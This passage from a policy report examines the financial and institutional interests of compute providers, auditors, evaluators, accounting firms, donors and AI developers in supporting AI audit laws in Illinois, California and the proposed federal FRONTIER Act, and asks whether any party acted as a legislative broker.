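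Compute providers are therefore unlikely to lobby as a bloc. If Microsoft and Nvidia both testified that a reporting rule was workable, lawmakers would have stronger evidence than if only one had, because the two companies have less reason to agree out of self-interest. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the rule protected OpenAI, in which both own shares.

### Advice from people who want to do the auditing

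Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, promoted independent verification organizations (IVOs) and backed California's Senate Bill 813, which Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney wrote. Fathom's plan resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Clark works for Anthropic, so someone from an AI developer helped shape the idea from the start.

Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer and keep it as a client, while Fathom's verifiers could in effect only refuse certification, which would probably lose them the client. Fathom has a stake in the law whether or not it earns audit fees, because an organization known for one proposal has good reason to want some version of it enacted, even one as weak as the final SB 813.

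Evaluators have a more direct interest in the rules. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators urged developers to give access to several evaluation groups at once. This would bring more work, and probably more influence, to organizations like those of some signatories. But the letter's terms for editorial control and conflicts of interest are harder to explain as an attempt to win business, because an evaluator that insisted on them could lose a contract.

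The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, Jefferson Public Radio reports, so not everyone who signed expected to be hired. The Gujarat experiment, whose researchers had no commercial interest in AI, also lends some support to the case for letting one group check another.

James and Chase Malackowski, the founders of the assurance company AIQA Global, argue for a new profession in The Korea Times. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical goods when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The comparison is a good argument for outside testing, but it leaves out a difference in who pays. Insurers wanted strict tests because they lost money when a building burned down, while an AI assurance company hired by a developer faces no such loss.

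The Malackowskis also judge their possible competitors, namely accounting firms, specialist evaluators and standards bodies, to be unready for the work. Their reading of Illinois law would exclude many of the evaluators, and if courts agreed, their company, AIQA Global, would have fewer rivals. They may still be right about the gaps, and they are open about their company. But a legislator should ask someone who does not sell audits for a second opinion on who the law excludes.

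Accounting firms gain from the wording of both state laws. Illinois requires auditors to work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants already know and most model evaluators do not. California's Assembly Bill 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules. There are good reasons for both clauses, since accountants have decades of experience in documenting evidence and already answer to a regulator. The text of the laws does not show whether legislators came up with the clauses themselves or an accounting firm suggested them.

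A recommendation is easier to believe when the people making it would give something up if it were adopted. The Malackowskis want peer review, among other safeguards, but American accounting firms already had peer review when Enron collapsed. Auditors would be giving up more if they asked for inspectors with the power to close their firms.

Nonprofit assessors that take no fees still need donors, and they could depend on a donor who owns shares in a company they assess. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety, is also an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's filings do not individually name most holders of less than 5 per cent, so readers might not learn of a donor's stake from them. A rule that assessors must disclose payments from developers would not reveal it either. Assessors would also have to disclose their large donors and those donors' holdings.

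### Why developers support rules on themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law that will require them to undergo annual audits. Anthropic had also endorsed California's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's lobbyists have since supported provisions of the federal FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner reports relayed by Amuse on X, which does not list the provisions. Vice President J.D. Vance said in September that seeing frontier companies ask for the rules made him uneasy.

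The companies may simply believe that AI is dangerous and that everyone should have to take precautions. Support for the Illinois law is only modest evidence of this, because the auditor checks whether a company followed a plan it wrote itself. The FRONTIER Act is a better test because it would let a licensed verifier find the plan itself inadequate. Lobbying by OpenAI to keep that clause, which could hurt the company, would be much stronger evidence than support for only other parts of the bill.

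A company might also support the bill because it wants uniform rules. The bill would override some state laws, with exceptions. A developer that sells the same model everywhere saves time and money by satisfying one authority instead of several, even if that authority is strict. This explains how a company could support both Illinois's audit requirement and a federal law that might displace part of it.

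Critics suspect that the companies want protection from rivals. Amuse on X cites Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who sees audit procedures as a natural place for industry to capture regulation. Large companies already have compliance departments and can keep an assessor on retainer, while a new developer may have to wait for one because assessors are scarce. Chris Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, replied that federal rules should target the few well-funded companies with the most advanced models.

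The bill's thresholds support Lehane up to a point. Only very large developers would have to retain an IVO. If this cost $50 million a year, Anthropic, with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would bring in that amount in under seven hours. A developer that had just crossed the bill's $5 billion revenue threshold would spend 1 per cent of its annual revenue. The cost is therefore heavier for the next challenger, but a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford it.

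Delay could do more damage, because smaller developers in the bill's middle tier would also need an annual audit and the few qualified auditors might serve the biggest clients first. The explanation about rivals would be stronger if OpenAI had lobbied to lower the thresholds or to limit the number of licensed assessors. Lehane's statement suggests that OpenAI did not want lower thresholds, but it was a public argument rather than proposed wording for the bill.

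Developers may also want protection from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted the presumption of reasonable care in the earlier version of SB 813 had much less reason to support the bill after legislators removed that presumption. Comparing each company's letters on the two versions would show whether its support fell after the change.

Anthropic's contracts suggest a financial motive that is harder to separate from concern about safety. At the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. The company had about $895 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, or nearly $6 billion a month. Amodei has said that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt a company that has bought too much capacity.

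If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would still have to pay these bills while its competitors took its customers. If a law slowed everyone, Anthropic would still have the bills but would lose fewer customers. A chief executive who cared only about safety and one who cared only about market share could therefore both ask for rules that bind the whole industry. They would disagree about a rule that made models safer but cost Anthropic more than its rivals, so Anthropic's response to such a proposal would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a general one.

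### Has an intermediary brokered an AI law?

Three features mark a broker in Iaryczower and Oliveros's model, and the table covers each one. The "first side" is the one that would otherwise have enacted its own policy. They did not apply their model to AI laws, so the comparison is this report's own, and the public record allows only a rough one.

| Possible broker | Did it carry votes between sides that would not deal directly? | Did it prefer the result to no rule and to the first side's rule? | Did it give more than it received? |
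|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, on California's SB 813 | No known pledge of votes | Probably preferred it to no rule; the other comparison is unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, on the Illinois law | Very unlikely, given the bill's large majority | Supported it over no rule; the other comparison is unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI, on the FRONTIER Act | No sign of it; a Republican and a Democrat sponsor the bill together | Nothing enacted | Unknown |
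| A cloud company or Nvidia, on the Remote Access Security Act | Very unlikely in the House, which passed it by 369 to 22 | Nothing enacted | Unknown |

Illinois is the easiest case because its bill passed with overwhelming support, so nobody had to buy a reluctant bloc's votes. The two companies' support may have made legislators more comfortable voting for it, but the model does not describe that ordinary kind of help.

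Fathom is a better candidate because several outcomes were possible in California, as the model requires. Legislators could have passed nothing, given certified developers strong protection in court, made audits compulsory, or, as they did, created a voluntary system with little legal protection. Fathom also had a policy stake. But there is no sign that any group of legislators promised to vote as Fathom directed, or that Fathom could have transferred such a promise to someone else. McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the auditor bills, could negotiate with their colleagues themselves. Ordinary amendments could have produced the same compromise.

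Fathom's main contribution seems to have been the design. Legislators who want to regulate AI but do not know how may adopt a ready-made plan just because it is useful to them. Offering a plan differs from brokering votes or passing on a lobbyist's private information, because anyone can read the plan and judge it.

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill. American lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on and give its total spending, but they need not include its position on a particular clause or what it offered anyone. Paying a legislator for a vote is a crime, so a legal transfer would have to be something else, such as help with an unrelated bill. Clinton and Gore's deals over NAFTA covered many issues, and a similar deal over AI might be visible only in a bill on farming or taxes. The lack of evidence for a broker is therefore weaker evidence against one than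 it looks, particularly for bills that passed narrowly or changed late.

Dated drafts, legislators' calendars and interviews with negotiators would help researchers learn which legislators' votes were missing before a company or nonprofit stepped in, what those legislators wanted instead, and who gave them a reason to change position. Companies' investor filings also show which rules would make a would-be broker richer or poorer.

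The FRONTIER Act could be a better test if its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress. Some members mainly want to stop states from writing their own AI rules, while others mainly want compulsory assessments. If the two groups strike a bargain themselves, they need no broker. If they refuse, a cloud company that wants one national rule might persuade the first group to accept assessments by promising it something else, such as investment in a member's district. To fit the model, the company would also have to control what happened to that group's votes, give up more to keep its promise than it received from the second group, and value the resulting law enough to make up the difference.
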